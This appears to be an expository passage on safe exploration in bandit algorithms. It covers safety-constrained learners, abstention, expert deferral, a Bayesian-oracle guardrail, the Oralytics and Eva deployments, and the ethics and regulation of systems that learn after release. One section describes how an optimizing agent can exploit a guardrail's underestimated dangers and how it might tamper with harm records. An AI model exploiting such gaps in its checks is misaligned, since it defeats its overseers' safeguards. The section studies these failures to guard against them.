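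| Plausible range of $s$ | Longest walk the app can suggest | Benefit lost per walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.50 hours | 0.60 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 1.00 hours | 0.20 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.11 hours | 0.11 |

The usual argument for optimism fails here because it requires the best action to be available. In the example, the app can't choose the best walk until it knows $s$ exactly. Amani and colleagues call the resulting extra loss the "regret of safety".

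Safe-LUCB starts with a testing phase in which it picks random actions from a set known to be safe. The length of this phase depends on the safety gap $g$, the difference between the limit on harm and the harm caused by the best safe action. If $g$ is positive and known, a testing phase of order $\ln T/g^2$ is enough to make the best action available, so halving the gap makes the phase about four times as long. The regret over $T$ rounds is then of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, the same as without the safety constraint.

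When the best action lies exactly on the limit, as in the walking example, the length of the testing phase and the regret are both of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. Explore-then-commit has the same rate. Over a million rounds, the regret is about 10,000 units instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. The same bound applies if the learner doesn't know the gap, so Amani and colleagues propose a variant that estimates the gap during testing and stops testing early when it can. The variant did better in their simulation, but they don't prove a regret bound for it. They leave open whether any learner could beat $T^{2/3}$ when the best action lies on the limit.

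All of this requires that the safe set can grow. It grows in the example because short walks reveal the patient's sensitivity, and linearity lets the app apply what it learns to longer ones. A small safe set makes learning slow. If the doctors could vouch only for walks a tenth as long, the signal would be ten times weaker with the same noise, and the app would need about a hundred times as many walks. If the only action known to be safe were no walk at all, the benefit would always be 0, so the app would learn nothing about $s$. It would then suggest no walks forever and lose a full unit every time. Amani and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the learner can take small steps in every direction from a safe starting point, which is impossible for an app that can only prompt or stay silent.

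Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, use such small steps. They require the expected reward of every action to stay above a threshold, and their algorithm blends a known safe action with an exploratory one. If the safe action earns 0.5, the threshold is 0.4 and the exploratory action might earn nothing, a blend of 80% safe and 20% exploratory still earns at least 0.4. They prove expected regret of order $\sqrt T\ln T$. Blending makes sense for doses or budgets. For prompts, the nearest equivalent is to send the risky one to a fifth of users, but this meets the threshold only on average, and those users bear all of the risk.

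A miscalibrated bound does more damage here than in CLUCB, because the learner is designed to go right up to the limit. Suppose the app narrows $s$ to between 0.6 and 0.7 when its true value is 0.8. The app then suggests walks of 1.43 hours, and the strain is 1.14 every time. This strain won't appear in the app's log, because the learner in Amani and colleagues' model observes only rewards. The rewards can eventually correct the estimate of $s$. But if the matrix $B$ is wrong, because strain rises faster than benefit for some patients, even unlimited reward data won't reveal the error.

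Even a valid bound limits only the expected harm of an action. A walk with acceptable average strain can still end in a collapse.

### When one mistake is too many

A learner can estimate how often a harm occurs only from rounds in which it might have occurred, so it finds out that a harm is common by causing it. If 1,000 prompts lead to no falls, the true rate could still be 0.3 per cent, because at that rate 1,000 prompts would lead to no falls about 5 per cent of the time. Lowering this upper limit to one in a million would take three million prompts without a fall.

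Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, formalize this difficulty in two theorems. In their model, a system either acts, by following an existing policy, or abstains and gets a reward of 0. The reward for acting is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to work in familiar cases, and the distance $\lVert x\rVert$ measures how unfamiliar a context is. The expected reward from acting can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

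Their first theorem concerns algorithms that always act in the first round, as many bandit algorithms do when they try every action once. If the reward from acting is $1-L\lVert x\rVert$ and contexts vary so widely that their average distance from the origin is infinite, such an algorithm has infinite expected regret. Optimistic exploration relies on later gains to make up for early mistakes, which is impossible in this case.

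The other theorem shows that caution can also lead to high regret. Suppose that over $T$ rounds every context lies at distance $T$ from the familiar cases. Acting might earn 1 each time or lose about $LT$ each time, and the learner can find out which only by acting. A single test loses about $LT$ in the bad case, while never testing forgoes a total reward of $T$ in the good case. So no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret without information from a source other than its own trials.

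One source is a human expert. *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) modifies the optimistic rule so that the learner defers to an expert when its estimate is too uncertain. The learner first finds the action with the highest upper confidence limit. If that action's interval is at least as wide as a chosen threshold $w$, the expert decides. Otherwise the learner acts alone. In the earlier example of two messages, LinUCB chose the newer one, whose interval ran from −0.1 to 0.9. That interval has a width of 1, so with $w=0.5$ the expert would decide under MixUCB.

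When the learner acts alone and the intervals are valid, its action is at most $w$ worse than the best one. This follows from the earlier argument for optimism, where the loss in a round is at most the width of the chosen action's interval.

The bound on the number of requests grows only logarithmically with the horizon, but it is proportional to $1/w^2$, so halving the threshold $w$ makes it about four times as large. For six features and $w=0.5$, ignoring some constants, the bound is about 13,000 requests in 10,000 rounds, which is no restriction. Over a million rounds it is about 20,000, or one round in fifty. The expert needn't report outcomes, because the learner can infer something about rewards from the expert's choice of action.

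In a simulation with three actions and 300 rounds, a learner that saw only the expert's choices stopped asking the expert for help after about 100 rounds. Learners that also saw the resulting rewards, or the expected rewards of all actions, stopped in fewer than 30. The simulated expert who picked actions made frequent mistakes, and the two learners that relied on those picks earned less in total than LinUCB. But unlike LinUCB, none of the three learners had a period of very low or negative average reward when acting without the expert. MixUCB also did well on heart disease and medical image data, where the simulated expert always gave the correct answer. Real doctors make mistakes, so those results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice.

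The guarantee limits how far an action falls short of the best one, but this does not necessarily limit harm. If every available action is dangerous, the learner may still take one. A rare catastrophe also barely affects a mean reward between 0 and 1. A one in 1,000 chance of killing the patient lowers an action's mean reward by about 0.001, far less than any practical threshold.

Miscalibration is a particular problem for MixUCB because it uses the miscalibrated uncertainty estimate to decide when to ask for help. In the two-message example, suppose someone had tuned LinUCB's multiplier on clicks and lowered it from 1 to 0.2. After three tries, the newer message's interval would be only 0.2 wide, and the learner would send the message without asking anyone. Su and colleagues assume valid confidence sets and cite results that provide them when the reward model is correct. In their tests on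 real data, however, the rewards were not linear as assumed, and in one case they were far from it.

### Abstaining in unfamiliar cases

When no expert is available, the learner can choose not to act. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar cases and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and keeps an average reward for each. It acts in a cell until the upper confidence limit on that cell's average reward is negative.

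The algorithm never experiments far from familiar cases, but closer to them it is as optimistic as UCB1 and will cause some harm before it stops. The size of the region where it experiments limits this harm. Acting is worthwhile in the most familiar case, and the expected reward falls by at most $L$ per unit of distance from it, so an action at distance $r$ loses at most about $Lr$. Liaw and Plaut set the radius to $\ln T$. With $L=1$, the largest expected loss from one action is then about 9 units for 10,000 rounds and 14 for a million. This rule allows larger mistakes in longer runs because there is more time to make up for them. A designer who could not accept a loss of 9 units would need a smaller region, whatever the horizon.

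With $n$ features, the regret grows like

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\cdot P\big(\lVert x\rVert\ge\ln T\big),$$

ignoring constants. The last term is the reward the learner gives up by abstaining in unfamiliar contexts. For any fixed distribution of contexts it grows more slowly than $T$, so the regret is sublinear. But with six features the exponent in the other term is already 7/8, and at 10,000 rounds the logarithms push that term far above the largest benefit the system could have missed. The theorem is better evidence that caution and learning are compatible than a guide to how much a real system would lose.

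The limit on harm depends on a correct estimate of $L$, not on a confidence interval. If the reward can actually fall by 10 per unit of distance, the largest loss over 10,000 rounds is about 92, and there may be no sign of this in the log beforehand. Some harms also change abruptly. For example, two patients may have nearly identical records except that one takes a drug that makes exertion dangerous. Good results for the patient who doesn't take the drug are then no evidence that exertion is safe for the one who does. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that $L$ may be unknown and that real rewards may not be smooth.

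### Listening to the most worried plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a check that could block dangerous actions by AI systems in general, and they use a bandit as their test case. The learner starts with a prior over a list of theories about the world and updates it as data arrive. Each theory gives a probability of harm for every action. The researchers bound the true probability of harm using the highest forecast among the theories that are still plausible. Averaging the theories' forecasts can be dangerous, because the true theory may be in the minority, while taking the highest forecast from any theory would be safe but would block almost everything.

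To decide which theories those are, rank them from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a share $\rho$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let $\mathcal I_t$ be the theories kept in round $t$, and let $P(i^*)$ be the prior probability of the true theory $i^*$. If $\rho<\delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, in every round and for every action,

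$$P(\text{harm}\mid i^*)\ \le\ \max_{i\in\mathcal I_t}\ P(\text{harm}\mid i).$$

The proof reuses the gambling argument behind the confidence bounds for linear rewards. Here the gambler's wealth is one divided by the true theory's current probability. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this wealth never grows by a factor of $1/\delta$, so the true theory's probability always stays above $\rho$ and the theory remains on the list of plausible theories. The argument also holds when the learner chooses its own data.

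A small example shows how much depends on $\rho$. Three theories started out equally likely, and their present probabilities are as follows:

| Theory | Probability now | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.5 |

With $\rho=0.05$, theory C drops out and the bound is 0.01, a guarantee that holds with probability 85 per cent. With $\rho=0.01$, theory C stays in and the bound is 0.5, which holds with probability 97 per cent. The ordinary average of the three forecasts is about 0.012, so here it is more cautious than the bound with $\rho=0.05$.

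The experiment used a bandit with ten actions, each described by ten features that were 0 or 1. An unknown vector of ten 0s and 1s determined which features added to the reward. If a reward exceeded a certain level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so an agent that favoured high rewards also risked an explosion. Each episode lasted at most 25 rounds, and a guardrail blocked any action whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a set threshold. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each of several guardrails, including one that had access to the true vector.

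When $\rho$ was near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\rho$ was near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. There are 1,024 possible vectors, all equally likely at the start, so the bound gives a 95 per cent guarantee only when $\rho$ is below about 0.00005, and at such values the guardrail rejects almost every action.

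Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10 per cent, because small risks add up. If each of 25 actions has a 10 per cent risk of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93 per cent. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over 10,000 decisions, the threshold for each decision would have to be about one in a million.

The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list and has a positive prior probability. If every theory on the list treats a patient's medication as irrelevant, none of them can predict a harm that depends on it, however much data arrives. The designer also needs a lower limit on the true theory's prior probability to choose $\rho$, and that limit may be tiny when the list contains a huge number of theories.

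Records of past harm can also mislead the learner. A user who collapses on a walk may never open the app again, and the log then shows only a missing reward. As long as harm is recorded correctly, a theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm make the same predictions, so data from that period can't distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough $\rho$ keeps both theories on the list with high probability. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering.

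In practice a neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in the approximation. As with Thompson sampling, an approximation with a small measured error can still leave out unlikely possibilities, and these may be the ones that predict harm. An agent that searches for high rewards among the permitted actions will tend to find the actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list correcting such errors as an open problem. A fixed rule, such as sending no prompts after ten at night, is much cruder, but it applies regardless of the learner's estimates.

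## Evidence from deployed systems

In September 2023, a contextual bandit began deciding when to send tooth-brushing prompts to dental patients in Los Angeles. The system, Oralytics, resembles the health app in the earlier examples, and its designers have published its model, prior and faults in unusual detail. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account. Each participant used an electric toothbrush with built-in sensors for 70 days. Twice a day, before the participant's usual brushing times, the bandit chose whether to send a prompt, making 140 decisions per person.

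The reward was brushing quality, measured in seconds, minus a penalty for prompting someone who had recently received many prompts. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that the penalty represents how much a prompt weakens the effect of later ones. A plain bandit would ignore this delayed effect.

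### How Oralytics chose

The learner saw five features $f$: the time of day, recent brushing, the recent number of prompts, whether the person had opened the app the day before, and a constant. In its linear model, a prompt adds $f^\top\beta$ to the reward. Ordinary Thompson sampling would send a prompt with the posterior probability that $f^\top\beta$ is positive. Oralytics used

$$P(\text{prompt})=\mathbb E\big[\rho(f^\top\beta)\big],$$

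where the average is over the posterior and $\rho$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from a lower limit above 0 to an upper limit below 1. Because of the limits, the system never became certain to prompt or certain to stay silent. The smooth curve makes the probabilities less sensitive to small changes in the data, so a repeat of the trial would be more likely to produce similar ones.

The prior was based on a pilot with ten participants. Its mean for the effect of a prompt was 53 extra seconds of reward if the person had opened the app the day before, with a standard deviation of 56. All other effects of a prompt had a prior mean of zero. On a morning when the brushing and prompt features are in the middle of their ranges, ordinary Thompson sampling with this prior would send a prompt 82 per cent of the time to someone who had opened the app and 50 per cent of the time to someone who hadn't.

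Every Sunday, the system updated the posterior with all participants' data so far. The designers pooled the data because brushing is variable. The model's noise has a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. If one person received prompts at half of 140 decisions, the estimated effect of a prompt would have a standard error of about 10.5 seconds. With data pooled from 72 people who all responded alike, the standard error would be about 1.2 seconds.

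People don't all respond alike, so Trella and colleagues fitted a simulator to each participant's data and reran the trial 500 times with pooling and 500 times with a separate model for each person. Average brushing was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 with separate models. The gain is too large to be simulation noise, but it is only a third of a second, and there was no clear difference at the 25th percentile of participants. The researchers also assumed that a prompt never makes anyone brush less, so their simulations couldn't show whether pooling would send harmful prompts to a few people.

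### Counting the participants

The papers give different participant numbers, mostly because they exclude different people. Trella and colleagues report 79 enrolled participants but analyse 72, because an engineering fault spoiled the saved data of seven. *SigmaScheduling* (2025), which proposes scheduling prompts based on the uncertainty in a person's brushing times, excludes four of those 72 for missing or corrupted data. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) excludes ten of the original 79 for synchronization problems, leaving 69. The monitoring paper's figure of 70 dates from before the trial ended. A registry copy, BiotechHunter's *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions*, lists 98, which is more than the 79 enrolled and ten pilot participants combined.

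Trella and colleagues left the trial's main planned analysis, of whether prompts improved brushing, for separate publication. The group's later papers on timing, monitoring and reproducibility address other questions. A follow-up trial is under way, with plans to enrol 230 people and finish in September 2027, according to another registry copy, Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*. Only one arm gets the coaching, so the trial can show whether the whole app helps, but not whether a learning algorithm outperforms a fixed schedule.

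### What went wrong in use

The designers wrote fallback rules in case of faults. Each morning the system scheduled prompts for the weeks ahead, and the phone stored the schedule when the participant opened the app.

- If the phone couldn't fetch a new schedule, it followed the last one it had.
- If the system couldn't build a schedule, it chose each action with probability 0.5.
- If data arrived malformed or late, the system stored them but left them out of the update.

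The coin flip has a statistical advantage over a fixed default, because analysts know its probability and can still use those rounds.

The trial needed all three rules. The learning service went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and again in January 2024, affecting 24. As more people joined, the system exceeded a limit on data requests per minute and got back empty responses. On another occasion, a separate program didn't wait long enough for the schedules and sent blank ones to some phones.

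*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults by severity. The most serious class includes action probabilities outside their limits and an unreasonable number of prompts. The team detected neither in Oralytics, though staff had to check for them by hand. In MiWaves, a similar system for reducing cannabis use, two programs had different lists of active participants and one person received the action meant for another, failures that even a perfectly calibrated posterior would not have prevented.

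Late prompts were a bigger problem, and no alarm covered them. Participants named their usual brushing times at the start, and the system never revised them. Gullapalli and colleagues counted 3,319 half-day windows with a prompt. Participants also brushed in 1,808 of these, and in 47.6 per cent of those cases they brushed before the prompt. About 860 prompts, or 26 per cent of the total, arrived too late to affect the brushing in their window. If the system still counts that brushing as the prompt's outcome, the estimated effect of a prompt shrinks towards zero, and the model can't distinguish a useless message from a late one.

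### Did it learn?

To see whether the algorithm had learned, Trella and colleagues tracked the estimated effect of a prompt divided by its posterior standard deviation,

$$\frac{f^\top\hat\beta}{\sqrt{f^\top\Sigma f}},$$

after each weekly update, where $\hat\beta$ and $\Sigma$ are the posterior mean and covariance of $\beta$. In some situations the ratio rose steadily. But random choices and noisy brushing can produce such a rise by luck, so the team checked it by re-sampling:

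1. They took the simulator and removed the average effect of a prompt in one situation, while changing its effect elsewhere as little as possible.
2. They ran the whole trial 500 times in this altered world, with the real entry dates and update days.
3. They compared the real curve with the 500 simulated ones.

They did this for 16 situations and described three. In the evening, for people who had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app, the real curve rose well above the simulated ones. On mornings after good brushing, with many recent prompts and the app opened the day before, it fell well below them. On mornings after poor brushing, with many recent prompts and the app unopened, the real curve also rose, but the simulated curves looked much the same, so the rise was probably due to chance.

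This is reasonable evidence that the posterior responded to real differences between situations. It is weaker than a formal test because the team judged the curves by eye. Even a formal test at the 5 per cent level would flag 0.8 of 16 situations on average if prompts never worked. The simulator also came from the same data. Because every participant had the bandit, the analysis can't show that they brushed more than they would have with prompts sent at random.

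### Why a bandit's data mislead

In bandit data, comparing average brushing with and without prompts can give a badly wrong estimate of whether prompts worked. Suppose prompts have no effect, and people brush for 100 seconds on average in the first month and 60 in the second as the novelty wears off. The bandit sends prompts in 20 per cent of rounds in the first month and 80 per cent in the second. With 100 rounds in each month, brushing averages 68 seconds after a prompt and 92 without one, so prompts appear to reduce brushing by 24 seconds.

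Inverse propensity scoring, described earlier, can correct this using the logged probabilities. It weights the 20 early prompts to count as 100 rounds and the 80 late prompts to count as another 100. Both averages become 80 seconds, which removes the false effect.

The system has to save these probabilities as it runs. Recomputing them later may fail if the software has changed, so Oralytics also logged its random seeds and code versions. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking such records by replaying the logged inputs and model states to see whether the system makes the same decisions.

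Oralytics also used the probabilities inside its reward model. It replaced the action $a$ of an ordinary regression, equal to 1 for a prompt and 0 for silence, with $a-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability of a prompt. This difference averages zero in any given situation, so a mistake in the model of ordinary brushing, such as a missed decline over time, is much less likely to distort the estimated effect of a prompt.

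A minimum exploration probability limits the weights: at 0.2, a single prompt counts as at most five rounds. The minimum also affects how much logged data can be used to predict how a new policy would do. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) describes a method that randomly discards logged records so that the rest look like data from the new policy, much as the replay method did in the Yahoo experiment. For a policy that always prompts, the method would keep about one record in five with a minimum of 0.2, and one in a hundred with a minimum of 0.01. Its guarantee assumes that all the records come independently from one fixed policy, which isn't true of a system that changes its policy every Sunday.

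### Thompson sampling and confidence intervals

Standard confidence intervals can fail even if nothing changes over time. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, show why with two equally good actions whose rewards have noise with standard deviation 1. After $t$ rounds, with $N_1$ and $N_2$ tries, Thompson sampling picks action 1 with probability

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{N_2}{t}}\,W_1-\sqrt{\frac{N_1}{t}}\,W_2\right),$$

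where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $W_a$ is the error in action $a$'s average, measured in standard errors. These standardized errors don't shrink as data accumulate. If each action has had 100 tries and the errors are 1 and −1, the learner picks action 1 in 92 per cent of rounds, although the two are equally good. The luck that affects an action's average thus also affects how often the learner tries it, and the usual normal approximation no longer holds.

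Ties matter because many trials are run to test whether two treatments are equally good. In simulations by Yan and Zhong, ordinary Thompson sampling rejected a true hypothesis of equal means more often than the intended 5 per cent.

Their remedy is to multiply the variance of each draw by a factor $\sigma$. With $\sigma=9.5$, the 92 per cent in the example falls to 68, so luck has less influence on the next choice. They prove that if $\sigma$ grows without limit as the horizon $T$ increases, however slowly, and not too fast, the number of tries of each action settles close to a predictable value. Actions tied for best get equal shares, and an action with gap $\Delta$ gets about

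$$\frac{2\sigma\ln(T/\sigma)}{\Delta^2}$$

tries. Ordinary intervals computed at the end of the run then have the right coverage in the limit, without any weighting.

This value of $\sigma$ increases exploration. For $T=3{,}200$ and a gap of 0.5, the formula gives about 440 tries of the inferior action, compared with about 65 at the usual logarithmic rate. Yan and Zhong used this value in 5,000 simulated runs with six actions, three of them tied for best. The 95 per cent intervals had close to 95 per cent coverage, while coverage under ordinary Thompson sampling was clearly lower. Regret increased moderately, by less than the theoretical bounds suggested.

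Earlier results justified wider draws because they prevent regret in high dimensions. Here, wider draws also make the data easier to analyse. But the theorem covers only bandits without contexts, with fixed mean rewards and a single analysis at a planned end, so it doesn't apply to Oralytics or to an experiment in which a manager checks the interval every week and stops when it looks good.

### Testing travellers at the Greek border

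Eva, a system that allocated COVID-19 tests, shows what known testing rates can contribute when there is no control group. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues described it in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Greece used Eva at 40 entry points from August to November 2020, when it could test only a fraction of arrivals. Travellers filled in a form before they arrived, with their country and region of origin, age and sex. Eva then worked in a daily cycle:

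1. It grouped travellers into types, using the characteristics that recent results had shown to be informative.
2. It estimated the infection rate of each type, and pulled the estimates for rarely tested types towards the average.
3. It gave tests to types with high estimated rates, and also to types whose rates were uncertain enough for a test to be informative.

Test results took up to two days, so a simple optimistic rule would have kept allocating batches of tests to the same uncertain type. Eva avoided this by treating tests still in the laboratory as if they had already reduced the uncertainty.

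The researchers estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules that used only public epidemic statistics. Greece didn't run these alternatives alongside Eva, so the team estimated the results of random testing by reweighting Eva's own results by how often it had tested each type of traveller.

Suppose there are 1,000 tests a day for 10,000 arrivals, of whom 2,000 are of a type with a 2 per cent infection rate and 8,000 are of a type with a 0.25 per cent rate. Random testing would find six cases on average. A targeted system that gives 800 tests to the first type and 200 to the second would find 16.5. To estimate the result of random testing from the targeted data, each case of the first type is counted as a quarter and each case of the second as four. The estimate averages six, but the second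 type yields no cases on most days, and a single case adds four. The method is therefore too noisy to rely on over a few days, though it is sound over a whole season.

The estimate supports using recent test results to decide which travellers to test. It doesn't isolate the value of exploration, because neither comparison is with a greedy rule that uses the same results. It also doesn't measure how many infections Eva prevented after travellers entered the country.

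### One baby on the control treatment

Reweighting requires patients on both treatments, and a 1985 trial in newborns had almost none on one of them. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues tested ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, on babies whose lungs were failing. To spare babies the worse treatment, they drew each baby's treatment at random from an urn that started with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. After a survival, they added a ball for the treatment used, and after a death, they added a ball for the other treatment.

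The first baby got ECMO and lived. The second got conventional care and died, which left three ECMO balls and one conventional ball in the urn. The next ten babies all got ECMO and lived. If ECMO never fails, the chance of ten ECMO draws in a row from that urn is 3/13, or 23 per cent, so a very lopsided trial was quite possible.

Statisticians then disagreed about how strong the evidence was. If the treatment made no difference, the second baby would have died either way. On that assumption, and if all twelve assignments were draws from the urn, the observed sequence of assignments had a probability of 1/26. Giving ECMO to all twelve babies would also have produced eleven survivors on ECMO, with a probability of 1/78. The two probabilities add up to 5.1 per cent, the p-value that Wei, a co-inventor of the urn method, reported in 1988.

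Begg showed in 1990 that considering only sequences with exactly one baby on conventional care gives a very different answer. In those sequences, there is a 62 per cent chance that the baby who died is the one on conventional care. This is because a death on ECMO would have added a conventional ball, so more babies would probably have received conventional care.

A Bayesian analysis avoids this choice, because the urn's known probabilities cancel out of the posterior. With uniform priors on both survival rates, the probability that ECMO is better is 98.9 per cent. But only one baby received conventional care, so the answer depends heavily on the prior, and a uniform prior leaves out doctors' existing experience with conventional care.

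The dispute led to more trials. In a Boston trial published in 1989, four of ten babies died on conventional care and none of nine on ECMO before the researchers switched everyone to ECMO. A British trial of 185 babies, published in 1996, largely settled the question: 59 per cent died on conventional care and 32 per cent on ECMO. The urn had protected babies in the first trial, but it arguably harmed others by leading to the later trials.

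### Who bears the cost of exploring

A minimum probability for each treatment would have made the 1985 trial easier to interpret, but at the British death rates, conventional care would have raised each extra baby's risk of death by 26 percentage points. In Oralytics, the same safeguard means that someone receives an unnecessary message. Minimum exploration continues to assign some people an action that the learner already estimates to be worse for them, so it needs an ethical justification as well as a statistical one.

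*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) raised the general problem of systems that experiment on users autonomously and at large scale. In an ordinary product test, a person decides which two versions to compare. A bandit makes thousands of such decisions without anyone reviewing each one, so its designers may not know which users are worse off because of exploration at any moment.

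Later theoretical work made this concern more precise. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018), Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues show that the presence of one group of users can lower the rewards of another, and that in some cases no algorithm can avoid this. In *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2020), Jung, Kannan and Lutz study a learner that watches another learner explore. The watcher's regret can stay below a constant, while the regret of a learner on its own must grow with the logarithm of the horizon. One group can therefore do nearly all the exploring while another gets the benefit.

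Oralytics enrolled about five people every two weeks, so the earliest participants got decisions that relied mostly on the prior, while later ones benefited from the data from those before them. With Eva, the main drawback of an exploratory test was that a more likely carrier went untested. This harmed the people whom that carrier later infected, who had no say in the decision.

The main argument for exploration is that not exploring also harms people. A company that gives everyone an untested default exposes them all to its unknown effects and learns little from the outcome. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, found that people often disapproved of a randomized comparison even when they accepted giving either option to everyone. This suggests that some people object to experimentation itself, not to the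 risk. The argument for exploration is strong when nobody knows which option is better, but it weakens as the learner's posterior comes to favour one.

Consent can justify some of the remaining burden of exploration, if people know what they are agreeing to. Oralytics participants joined a registered trial with ethical review. They could agree in advance only to a rule for changing the prompts, because the later probabilities depended on data that didn't exist yet. The designers made as few ad hoc changes to the algorithm as possible so that other scientists could replicate the trial, and this also kept the rule largely the same after people had joined. In the Boston ECMO trial, by contrast, doctors sought consent only from the parents of babies assigned to ECMO. Users of commercial services usually agree to general terms with little information about exploration. In the United States, the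 federal rules on research with human subjects mainly cover federally funded studies, so a company that tests changes to its own product often needs no ethical review.

### Rules for systems that learn after release

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. For high-risk systems that continue to learn, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to take measures against such feedback loops. One example is a greedy learner that stops collecting data on a good action.

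Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, except for changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. A provider could therefore get an update rule and its limits approved once, instead of seeking approval after every update.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

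In the United States, a similar exception for medical devices has been law since December 2022. Under section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan. Changes that follow the plan then need no new submission. The FDA's nonbinding guidance for AI devices, finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as changes that engineers make.

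A brushing app might fall outside both sets of rules, because the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk uses and the FDA leaves most low-risk wellness products alone. Neither the Act nor section 515C sets a limit on exploration for the systems it covers. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it doesn't specifically require them to record the probability of each action.
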